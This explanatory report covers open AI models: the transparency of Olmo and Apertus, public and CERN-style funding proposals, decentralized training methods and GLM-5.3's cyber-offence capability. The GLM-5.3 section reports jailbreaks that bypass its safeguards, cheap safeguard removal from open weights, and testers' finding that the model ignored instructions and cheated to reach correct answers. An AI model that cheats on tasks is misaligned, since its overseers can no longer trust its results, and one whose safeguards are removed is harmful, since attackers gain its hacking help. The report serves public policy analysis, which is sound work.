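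To test this, Hernández-Cano and colleagues planted passages from old books in the training data, some of them 128 times, and prompted the finished model to continue them. The model reproduced only 22 of the 10,672 passages mostly word for word, all from famous works such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible. The team traced these cases to other copies of the works on the web. Those copies had different line breaks, so the formula put the gaps in different places, and the model could learn from one copy the words missing from another.

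Someone with only the weights could have found that the model recited Shakespeare but would have had to guess why. Outsiders have investigated Olmo in similar ways, and Ai2 lists findings about unintended behaviour, gaps in medical knowledge and the reuse of human writing. One Oxford study examined how the frequency of names in the training data affects the information a model can give about them, which would be very hard without the data.

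A published recipe also lets one lab test its ideas against another's. The Swiss team repeated part of the training of Olmo 2, an earlier Ai2 model, using its own design, which it found to be 30–40% more efficient. Sharing such results could save labs a lot of work. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates that exploratory work takes up 82% of some training efforts.

Few people can afford to retrain Apertus from scratch, however complete the recipe is. Ai2 addressed this on November 30, 2026 by releasing five much smaller models and 1,707 checkpoints. *Introducing Olmicro* reports that the initial training of the smallest takes about a day on one machine with eight chips. That is about 192 chip-hours, or less than $1,000 even at twice the price used above. A university class could remove one source of data, retrain the model and see what changed.

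Small models can also help researchers predict what larger ones will do. A trend line through the scores of the four smaller Olmicro models predicted the score of the fifth, which has 2.7 billion parameters, to within 0.3 points. But Kimi K3 has about a thousand times as many parameters, so extending the line that far would be unwise.

### The gap in ability

Olmo is far weaker than open-weight models of about the same size. Design for Online's *AllenAI* gives its score on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. The other models' scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) and a second post it published later that April (2026).

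| Model | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 Think, 32 billion parameters | 13.9 |
| Google's Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 39 |
| Alibaba's Qwen3.5, 27 billion parameters | 42 |
| Best open-weight model of any size, April 2026 | 54 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (closed) | 60 |

The comparison is rough, because Olmo's score may come from a different version of the index. Artificial Analysis' page on Olmo 3.1 lists no score on the newer version 5.0. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 are also a few months newer than Olmo. But these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 25 points.

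Apertus has similar weaknesses. Swissinfo reports that, on the Swiss team's own benchmarks, the original 70-billion-parameter model is well behind open-weight models of its size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that builds on Apertus, estimated that it was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, found version 1.5 better but has not yet used Apertus in client projects, because the model's answers don't stick closely enough to their sources.

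Apertus does well at a narrower range of work. The canton of Ticino is moving its translation of official documents to Apertus, and the biggest beneficiary is its migration office, which handles sensitive papers in several languages. Artificialy often prefers Apertus for such jobs. "We're not doing charity," its head of deep learning told Swissinfo. Apertus was downloaded six million times in its first year or so, but in September 2026 its community manager knew of only about 70 outside deployments.

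The gap doesn't seem to be mainly due to a shortage of compute for the main training run. Training Apertus took 6.7 × 10²⁴ operations. The earlier example assumed 30 trillion tokens of text and a model with as many active parameters as Meta's Muse Spark Open, which would take 7.6 × 10²⁴. If Meta used roughly that much text, it made a much stronger model with a main run of similar size.

Meta could also draw on years of experiments, a more efficient design and expensive training after the main run. The data rules probably hurt Apertus too. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages, told Swissinfo that true openness makes some data unavailable, which affects performance. Requiring permissive licences for training examples would probably exclude the outputs of most closed models, which Chinese developers are accused of using on a large scale.

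### Are they commons?

Elinor Ostrom studied why some shared resources last for centuries while others collapse. One of her cases was Törbel, a Swiss mountain village whose residents have shared alpine meadows since the fifteenth century. Only citizens could graze cows there, and nobody could send more cows to the meadows than they could feed through the winter. Cow owners contributed to the upkeep, an official fined anyone who broke the limit, and the villagers voted on the rules. The case illustrates five of Ostrom's conditions for a lasting commons: clear membership, contributions from those who benefit, monitoring, sanctions, and a say in the rules.

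Using a model file does not use it up, so neither project needs to limit who uses its models. Computers and staff time are scarce, but membership in the group that shares them is clear. CSCS decides which research projects get time on Alps, and Ai2 controls its own machines. However, the members are researchers, and most people who use the models are not members.

Neither project meets the condition on contributions. Users owe nothing, however much they gain, so taxpayers and donors pay. Some people help anyway. They can report bad answers on a page the Swiss team set up, and Hack Apertus' *Build on Apertus* invites them to a series of hackathons running until May 2027. *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant* (Anchisi, 2026) reports that the Swiss company Proton added Apertus 1.5 to its AI assistant in September 2026, giving the developers direct feedback from everyday use for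 the first time.

Outsiders can monitor the developers well by inspecting the data and code, but the developers cannot see what people do with downloaded copies. They also have almost no sanctions against misuse. CSCS could refuse someone machine time, but nobody can take back a model that someone has already downloaded.

The same difficulty affects people who want their personal details removed. The Swiss AI Initiative adds their requests to its filters and promises new weights at least twice a year. But it can only advise users to replace their old copies, so anyone who wants to keep the deleted information can do so.

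Users have no formal say in the rules of either project. Staff of the three Swiss institutions update Apertus, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Apertus*. They train it to follow a published charter of values, which Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) presents as a way to make those values transparent. Hernández-Cano and colleagues list learning more about Swiss people's preferences as future work. Website owners, however, can veto the use of their own text, which is more control than most developers give them.

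Apertus and Olmo are therefore public goods that experts provide, and only to a small extent commons that their users govern. Kostakis and Tympas want public money to go directly to communities, through shared computing cooperatives and purchasing rules that favour projects under democratic control. They point to the GovAI Coalition, in which hundreds of American government bodies set standards for buying AI together. If cantons, hospitals and newsrooms that use Apertus paid a subscription and elected part of its steering committee, they would both contribute to the model and have a say in its rules. The model could still be free to everyone else.

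### Public budgets and private ones

Ai2's largest award is worth $152 million over five years, with $77 million from Nvidia and the rest from the National Science Foundation. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $152 million on compute about every day and a half. Renting as many chips as Alps has would cost about $235 million a year at $2.50 per chip per hour, or a little more than two days of Anthropic's spending. Other scientists also need Alps, so Apertus cannot use all of it, and Swissinfo reports some debate over the share Apertus already uses.

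In February 2025 the European Commission announced a larger public programme, a €20 billion fund for several "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. The Commission expects private companies to invest alongside governments. The fund would cover a little over half a year of Anthropic's compute spending. The machines are also meant for many companies and researchers, so only part of their time could go to a single free model.

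The money is scarce, and funders can easily redirect it. Ai2's main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation that prefers practical applications to expensive frontier research, according to The Decoder. Hannaneh Hajishirzi, who led Olmo, left for Microsoft. Ali Farhadi stepped down as chief executive to work on AI at a larger scale, and the board's chair told GeekWire that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". Ai2 released software for training larger models in October 2026, but it announced no larger Olmo in its news from August to November.

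### Three plans for something bigger

Konwinski's proposed research commons would have less money than the biggest labs, but it would still need frontier-scale compute, top researchers and access to the best existing models. Relying on those models would leave it partly dependent on the companies it is meant to balance. Konwinski describes a policy under which Anthropic could have silently given worse answers to people who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers complained, but another company could adopt a similar one.

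His better argument is about safety. Medicine and aviation became safer because outsiders could look for mistakes and publish them, and he thinks AI needs the same scrutiny. The research on Olmo supports this, since people have learned useful things from it even though it is not a frontier model. A commons with a few hundred million dollars a year might do more good by studying how models go wrong than by building one that is always slightly out of date. But it could not find faults that appear only in the strongest models unless their owners gave it access.

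In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier propose a "public option" for AI as an alternative to the state owning shares in AI companies. National or state governments would build and run their own models under democratic control. Private companies could still operate, but they would have to offer something at least as good to win customers. Sanders and Schneier cite Apertus as the first example and praise its transparency and respect for copyright more than its performance. They distinguish public AI from "sovereign AI", a label that technology companies use to sell equipment to governments without giving the public any control over it.

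Like any free model, a public model limits prices only for work it can do well enough. Ticino's migration office could turn down an expensive private translation service because Apertus is good enough. A software company would not consider replacing Claude with Apertus, and it can already use the much stronger Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 to bargain for a lower price. For now, a public model's main advantage over these is trust, because users know where its training data came from and have less reason to worry about a foreign supplier's motives.

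Others have called for a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954 because none could easily afford particle accelerators alone. Members pay according to national income but have one vote each on the council. The founding treaty requires the laboratory to publish its results and stay out of military work. In 1993 CERN put the software for the World Wide Web in the public domain, and supporters of open AI would like to follow that precedent.

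An AI laboratory modeled on CERN would spread the cost across countries. But CERN's budget is under $2 billion a year, which is less than Anthropic spends on compute in three weeks, so governments would have to pay many times more. CERN's members can also easily agree to publish its results, because knowing the mass of a particle gives no country a military or commercial advantage. A frontier model could give its holders both, so members might start to regret the publication rule just as the laboratory began to succeed.

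### Who would control a public frontier model

A government that pays for a frontier model could decide its values, who uses it first and whether anyone else gets the weights. That could replace a company's control with that of a state, which already has an army and a police force. The people behind Apertus also want a kind of control. Antoine Bosselut, one of its leaders, says that without such a model Switzerland would have "no control over the future of AI in this country", according to Swissinfo's *Swiss AI is forging a different path from US and Chinese giants*. He fears that a foreign developer could cut the country off overnight.

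At the present scale, this is not much of a danger. If a future Swiss government made Apertus promote its policies, people could see the change in the published data, keep an older version or switch to another model. AI Singapore has already shown that outsiders can adapt Apertus for their own purposes. Full openness protects users more than open weights alone would, because they could also train a successor from the recipe if they found the money.

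The protection would weaken as the model approached the frontier. Fewer people could afford to retrain it, and the government would have stronger reasons to keep it secret, some of them good. A responsible government might refuse to publish a model that could help someone attack a power grid. It would then be in the same position as a closed lab, except that no regulator would oversee it.

States can control privately owned AI too. In June 2026, an order from Washington led Anthropic to disable two of its models. Public ownership would make such control easier and remove a company that might object or go to court. On the other hand, voters can dismiss a government, a power that Anthropic's customers do not have over its board.

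The risk depends heavily on how the project is set up. A ministry that ran the only frontier model would be a worse guardian than a laboratory with several member states, independent directors and a legal duty to publish. Governments could also fund two or three public laboratories, so that none had a monopoly. Each safeguard would make the project slower or more expensive, and it would already be short of money. A duty to publish would need an exception for dangerous models, and whoever decided when it applied would hold much of the power that the project was meant to disperse.

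## Training models on many people's computers

Some researchers hope to avoid relying on companies or governments by having thousands of people train a model together over the internet, on chips they already own or rent. Groups have trained models of up to 72 billion parameters this way, but with about a thousandth of the compute used for a frontier model.

### Why training needs fast links

In ordinary training, each chip processes part of a batch of text and calculates how the weights should change. The chips then combine their results before starting the next batch. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that the chips have to update one another several times a second.

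Data centres connect their computers with special cables, which Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, say carry tens to hundreds of gigabytes a second. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second, more than a thousand times slower. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that with ordinary methods, computers connected at that speed would need about 5,000 years to train a model like DeepSeek's V3.

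Unreliable machines are another problem, because a single failure can stop the whole run. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Meta could restart its own chips, but a volunteer may leave at any moment and not come back.

### Training apart and sharing less

Most current methods build on *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind method that lets each site work alone for long periods.

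1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own portion of the training text.
2. Each site trains its copy for 500 steps without contacting the others.
3. It then sends the difference between its new weights and the ones it started with.
4. The software averages these differences, uses the average to update the shared model, and sends the result back to every site.

This worked as well as ordinary training, with 500 times less communication, for eight sites and models of up to 400 million parameters. But the copies of the model drift apart while they train separately, and training becomes less efficient as more sites are added. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the compute. By a simple extrapolation, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre to get the same result.

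*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) added heavy compression. Contributors each trained alone for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then shared a shortened version of their changes. A contributor with a 60-megabit upload speed would save time as follows.

1. The model has 72 billion weights. At 32 bits each, a full set of changes is 2.3 trillion bits and takes 10.7 hours to upload. Ordinary training would require an upload like this after every step, and each step takes only 40 seconds to compute.
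2. Sharing once every 30 steps leaves one 10.7-hour upload for every 20 minutes of work, so the chips still sit idle 97% of the time.
3. The contributor sends only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. That is 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072, or 146 times less. The upload now takes about 4.4 minutes.

The software saves what it leaves out and adds most of it to later updates, so little information is lost for good. The example doesn't include the time needed to download everyone else's changes. The real contributors had faster connections, and sharing took them an average of 70 seconds per round.

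### The runs so far

| Model | Date | Size | Training text | Contributors and hardware | Over the internet? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | Up to 14 approved sites with 112 data-centre chips | Yes |
| INTELLECT-2 | 2025 | 32 billion | Reinforcement learning only | More than 800 machines | Yes |
| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion tokens | Approved contributors | Yes |
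| Node0 | September 2025 | 7.5 billion | 37 billion tokens | More than 1,700 consumer chips | Yes |
| INTELLECT-3 | November 2025 | 106 billion | Further training of an existing model | 512 data-centre chips | No |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | At least 70 contributors, with 8 or more data-centre chips each | Yes |
| Pluralis-8B | May 2026 | 8.6 billion | About 500 billion tokens | 330 machines, mostly with consumer chips | Yes |
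| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 13 billion | 62 billion tokens | A test of new software | Yes |

The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on computers on three continents, but it trained INTELLECT-3, its largest model, on a single cluster of Nvidia H200 chips, according to Sacra's *Prime Intellect* and Epoch AI.

Nous Research trained a model called Consilience on its Psyche network. The company's *The Next Phase of Psyche* calls this the largest distributed run of its kind up to then, and says the company would move "from provability to performance". The model was weak. Lidin and colleagues tested one version on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, and it scored 24.2%, about what guessing would achieve. Nous later used Psyche to make Hermes 4.3, but started from an existing model, Seed-OSS-36B, so the network did only the later stages of training.

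Covenant-72B did much better, scoring 67.1% on the same exam. Meta's Llama 2 of similar size scored 65.6% after training on nearly twice as much text, but it dates from July 2023. *ImportAI 449* describes Covenant-72B as a model that people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024.

Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could join the Covenant run without permission. At the $40,000 per chip assumed earlier, eight chips would cost about $320,000, which most people could not afford.

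Pluralis Research, a company that wants contributors to own the models they train, has come closer to using ordinary people's computers. Its *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* describes the Node0 run, and its *What is Agora?* lists later runs. For Pluralis-8B, the software divided the model's layers into seven stages. Each machine held one stage, did its part of the calculation and passed a compressed result to a machine holding the next stage, so nobody needed a computer large enough for the whole model. Training continued even though machines joined 669 times and left 607 times in 40 days. Avraham and colleagues found that the network was 63% as efficient as a data centre, so it needed about 1.6 times as much computing power for the same work.

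### How far this could scale

The main Covenant-72B run took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations by the usual formula, more than any other internet-based run in the table. Apertus took 14 times as many. Epoch AI found that the largest distributed runs used about a thousandth as much compute as Grok 4, a frontier model xAI released in July 2025. Frontier runs have probably grown since then.

Distributed training runs have grown faster than frontier runs since 2020, by about 20 times a year compared with five. Epoch AI estimates that distributed training would catch up in about five and a half years if both rates continued. It thinks the methods could work at frontier scale but doubts that contributors will gather enough chips this decade.

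Two older networks suggest how much computing power people might pool to train a model. Folding@home, which used volunteers' computers to simulate proteins, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at its peak. At that speed, a network could do about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, roughly enough to train GPT-4. Bitcoin's network, where people earn money by running the machines, contains about $30 billion of equipment. The same amount spent on AI hardware could support a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ operations, which would have been enough for a frontier model at the end of 2025.

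The second figure is 150 times the first, so payment may matter a great deal. Even so, $30 billion is less than Anthropic now spends on compute in a year. Large companies can also use the new methods to pool their own chips, over much better cables than volunteers have. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes community projects from companies that link their own distant data centres, and Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how one company could spread a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites.

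A single donor can currently provide more compute than any of these networks. Marin, a project that began at Stanford University, publishes its code, data and experiments as the work proceeds. In August 2026 it started training a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, on 11 Nvidia systems with 72 chips each. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) puts the planned total at 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly six times the Covenant run. The compute was a gift from the foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and his wife Lori, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Outsiders can learn a lot from Marin, but training another model of this size may require another gift.

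Distributed projects may still be useful without reaching the frontier. In October 2026, the Decentralization Research Center published a survey of alternatives to concentrated AI, based partly on 36 interviews. It found that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training remained concentrated, but working alternatives existed everywhere else.

### Paying contributors with tokens

Covenant AI, the company that organised the Covenant run, released the weights under the permissive Apache licence. It paid contributors through Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network that rewards people for AI-related work.

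Strangers who are paid for computing may cheat, so the software tested whether each contributor's changes reduced the model's errors on a small sample of text. If the changes helped more with random text than with the text assigned to that contributor, the software gave the contributor a negative score, because they might have copied someone else's work. On average, about 24 contributors submitted changes in each round, and the software used changes from about 17 of them.

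This arrangement gives the public a free model and contributors an income in tokens. Because anyone can run the model without paying Covenant AI, that income depends on other people wanting to buy the tokens. In effect, buyers of the cryptocurrency paid for the training, and they would probably stop buying if they lost confidence in its price.

### A model that no contributor can copy

Long (2025), the founder of Pluralis, argues in *A Third Path* that volunteer computing "will never reach the scale required" for the best models. He proposes giving contributors partial ownership, so that they share what the model's customers pay.

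Competing hosts would undercut the owners if they could copy the weights. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a way to stop any participant from ever holding all the weights. Splitting the model into stages is not enough, because a cheat could leave and rejoin under different names until they had collected every stage. So the software keeps changing the stages in ways that cancel out across the whole model, which keeps its output the same but is meant to stop stages collected at different times from working together.

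Suppose, for example, that one stage multiplies a number by 6 and the next multiplies it by 5, for a total of 30. The software doubles the first multiplier and halves the second, giving 12 and 2.5. Later it multiplies the first by 5 and divides the second by 5, giving 60 and 0.5. The total is still 30. But a cheat who copied the 12 on Monday and the 0.5 on Tuesday gets 6, which is useless. The real system does this with large random matrices and then deletes them:

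V → VT and U → T⁻¹U, so (VT)(T⁻¹U) = VU

Here V is the last matrix of one stage, U is the first matrix of the next, and T is the random matrix.

In tests on two models of roughly a billion parameters or fewer, 10,000 such changes had almost no effect on performance. Repairing a mismatched set of stages by further training took at least 60% as much text as training from scratch. A thief would therefore need to do substantial training, but could still need less than someone starting from scratch, and nobody has shown that the protection holds for a frontier model. The protection also depends on who runs the network. In the Pluralis-8B run, Pluralis's own services saved checkpoints and controlled who could join, so the company could presumably have assembled the whole model.

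Not giving users a copy of the model removes the benefits of open source that do most to prevent capture, although Long calls it a "single compromise" that preserves every benefit. Airbnb can keep a copy of Qwen and choose where to run it, but a customer of a Pluralis model could do neither, and no competing host could offer a lower price. If too many contributors switched off their machines, the model would disappear.

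Ownership might start out widely spread but become concentrated. If shares follow the compute people contribute, a cloud company that supplies 60% of it gets 60% of the shares. If people can also sell their shares, an investor can buy them from thousands of contributors. This arrangement could still be fairer than having one owner, and it would make it harder for a user to copy the weights and remove the safeguards. But like other companies' shareholders, the owners would have reasons to keep prices high.

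### Who controls the network

Tokens don't necessarily give their holders control. In April 2026, a month after the Covenant-72B paper, Covenant AI left Bittensor and accused Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of keeping authority over a network that was supposed to have no one in charge. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Bittensor's token fell by 15%. Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, alleged that Steeves controlled the three-person group whose keys approve upgrades to the network. Steeves denied suspending payments to Covenant's projects but did not respond to the allegation that he controlled the group, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*.

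Goertzel criticised Meta for keeping power over its system, but SingularityNET, which Ben Goertzel founded in 2017, raises similar doubts. It is mainly a marketplace where developers sell AI services for tokens. Token holders can vote on some decisions, and in 2024 they approved merging their token with those of two other projects. But developers can keep their models closed, and holding tokens doesn't entitle anyone to a model's weights or a share of its earnings. Anyone can buy tokens, so a rich buyer can gain more influence than the people who use or build the services.

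Anyone who had downloaded Covenant-72B could keep using it despite the dispute at Bittensor. If the model had existed only in pieces on the network, its users would have needed the two sides to keep cooperating.

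## GLM-5.3: a capable model that cannot be recalled

People who had downloaded Covenant-72B could ignore the dispute at Bittensor because nobody could take their copies away. Nobody can take copies away from criminals either, if they download a model that is good at breaking into computers. Z.ai announced such a model, GLM-5.3, on August 14, 2026, but delayed publishing the weights because it considered the model so capable.

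Z.ai planned to delay the model's open release by two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Only selected partners could use the model in the meantime. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly delaying an open release for safety reasons. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then released the weights under the permissive MIT licence, which makes GLM-5.3 about as close to ownerless as any model near the frontier.

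### Tests of its hacking skills

An attacker breaks into a system by finding a vulnerability (a mistake in its software) and then developing an exploit (a program that takes advantage of the mistake). Reaching valuable data often takes many more steps. A model can be good at some of these steps and poor at others.

Z.ai's own scores show such a difference. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, while Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 had scored 83.8%, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). On ExploitBench, which CAISI describes as a test of developing complete exploits for a given vulnerability, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%. EvoLink, which resells access to GLM-5.3, points out that Z.ai's table gives Mythos 5 a score of 78.

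On September 17, CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work. Anthropic published its own tests on September 29 in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which compared the model with Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had withheld in April. The paper found that both could build complete exploits without human help. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56.

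Irregular, which tests AI for security risks, had GLM-5.3 attempt 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three of them at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) calls this the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, though still behind the leading models. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at developing exploits as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

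| Tester | Task | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Reproduce known flaws | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| Z.ai | Build exploits for known flaws | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78% |
| Anthropic | Build complete exploits | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 |
| Irregular | Complete attacks with several stages | 3 of 13, at least once | Behind leading models |

The length of the task explains some of the disagreement, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found when it tested GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, as closed models released four months before it. AISI also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into, or roughly 20 hours for a human expert. GLM-5.2 got only as far in that network as a model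 almost seven months older. AISI gives more weight to the short tasks because it has many more of them, and it warns that the simulated network has no defenders trying to stop the attack.

The measured gap also depends on which closed model is used for comparison. Mythos Preview came out in April, so by Anthropic's comparison Z.ai was less than five months behind. But Z.ai's ExploitBench score was still well below that of the newer Mythos 5. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks of hacking skill into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. Open models will look far behind just after a jump like that and much closer a few months later.

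Testers also count successes differently. Irregular credited the model with any attack it completed once, while Anthropic's figure counts every attempt. If a model succeeds with probability p on each try, its chance of at least one success in n independent tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, or about 12%. At that rate, ten independent attempts would give it a 72% chance of at least one success. Attempts aren't actually independent, because a model tends to keep failing on the same hard targets. But an attacker can usually make many attempts and needs only one to work.

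Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of open ones, just as Z.ai has a reason to advertise its model's skill. The American, British and Japanese government institutes have less at stake, and their findings support the main claim that open models have become much better at hacking. The scores may still overstate GLM-5.3's ability somewhat. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular also found the model ignored instructions and cheated to get correct answers, which would also make it a risky assistant for defenders.

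### The South Korean bank breaches

In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. In *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, Smalley (2026) reports that the attacks exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more financial institutions, and calls them the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector. Shinhan Bank said the attack exposed data on about 25,000 of its customers, including their names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits. KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 affected customers and Hana Bank 89.

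Investigators found traces of ARTEX, a Chinese program that uses AI to look for weaknesses in a network and plan a way in. *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026) explains that such a tool can make attacks faster and broader. Security companies use similar programs to test their clients' defences.

CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported on October 7 that the attacker had used ARTEX with DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, and had used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 in separate sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. CrowdStrike thought the attacker was probably after money (Lee, 2026, *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*). It believed the attacker spoke Chinese but did not identify anyone (The Korea Times, 2026, *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks*).

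This is good evidence that the attacker used an open model, but much weaker evidence that the attack depended on one. GLM-5.3 was one of several models involved. Without it, the attacker would still have had the others, including an American model, as well as an American company's programming tool. If the attacker rented the models from a hosting company, that company could have monitored the requests and closed the account, as it could with a closed model. The attacker could have avoided this control only by running a private copy.

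The day before CrowdStrike's report, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. He took this as evidence against a ban on open models. CrowdStrike's report weakened his argument because the breaches were serious for the customers. It didn't refute the argument, since thieves stole bank data long before they had AI.

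### What Z.ai can no longer do

The developer of a closed model can monitor it for misuse, block the people responsible, fix safeguards that fail and withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses all these options once it publishes the weights.

According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai built systems to screen risky requests to GLM-5.3 and monitor its work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring work only where someone chooses to run them, and a criminal with a private copy won't. The training to refuse is part of the weights, so it comes with the download, but people who have the weights can change them. The House Homeland Security Committee's joint report estimates that removing the safeguards takes a few thousand dollars of compute. By comparison, developers spend millions on even a fairly cheap training run.

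Many users wouldn't need to go that far. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place. In July, CAISI tested Kimi K3 with AISI and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive work either.

Z.ai can release a safer GLM-5.4, but attackers will keep GLM-5.3. It should become less dangerous over time because defenders can use it to find and fix the weaknesses it can exploit, though software that nobody updates will stay vulnerable.

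### Marginal risk, then and now

Smith and colleagues advise judging a release by its marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out this approach most fully in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argue that the right measure of an open model's risk is the harm it adds, not all the harm people might do with it, because some of that harm would happen anyway. Their six steps for working out the added harm can be applied to the Korean breaches.

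1. Specify the threat. In this case, a thief uses AI agents to steal bank customers' data.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models. It was already considerable. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) noted in June that researchers could find many of the same bugs as Mythos without using such models.
3. Assess the existing defences. At several large banks they failed.
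4. Look for evidence of what open models add. CrowdStrike connected GLM-5.3 to the attack, but the attacker's other tools make its contribution hard to isolate.
5. Ask how easily people can defend against the added risk. Banks can run the same models on their own systems, though they also have to fix what they find.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The largest uncertainty here is whether the attacker could have done as much without open models.

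Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to earlier studies of misuse and concluded that the research was insufficient to establish how much risk open models added.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), by Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, had taken a more cautious view a year earlier. It accepted that open source had done a great deal of good, but argued that some future models would be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first. Because nobody can undo a release, it recommended that developers assess the risks beforehand and look for other ways to provide the benefits, such as controlled access for researchers. Seger and colleagues wanted evidence that a very capable model was safe before its release, while Kapoor and colleagues would restrict open models only if there was evidence of added harm.

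Seger and colleagues were right that safeguards are weak. GLM-5.3 also gave everyone a skill that Anthropic had withheld from the public a few months earlier, so its marginal risk was greater than that of the models people were debating in 2023. But the known harm so far is much less than they feared. Three months is a short time to judge by, since companies can take months to notice a break-in.

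Measuring each release against what is already available can also hide how the harm adds up. Suppose each new open model raises the yearly damage from hacking by 3%. No single release looks very harmful, but ten of them raise the damage by 34% (1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34). Kimi K3 was already free when Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which makes GLM-5.3 look less important, and GLM-5.3 will do the same for the next release. A regulator should therefore also look at the total risk.

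Testing one skill at a time could also miss the main effect. *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, by the security researcher Joshua Saxe, argues that no single task holds most criminals back, so an AI agent that helps with many tasks could change their business more than one that excels at finding bugs. Saxe imagines criminals managing teams of agents through the stages of an attack. Price also matters. In AISI's simulated network, one long attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but 71 attempts with it would cost about as much as one with Opus.

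### Biological weapons

Biology is more frightening, because an engineered disease could kill far more people than a bank breach. The best direct evidence so far is reassuring but limited. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to do a core set of biology tasks in a real laboratory, either with AI models or with only the internet. The core tasks were completed by 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant.

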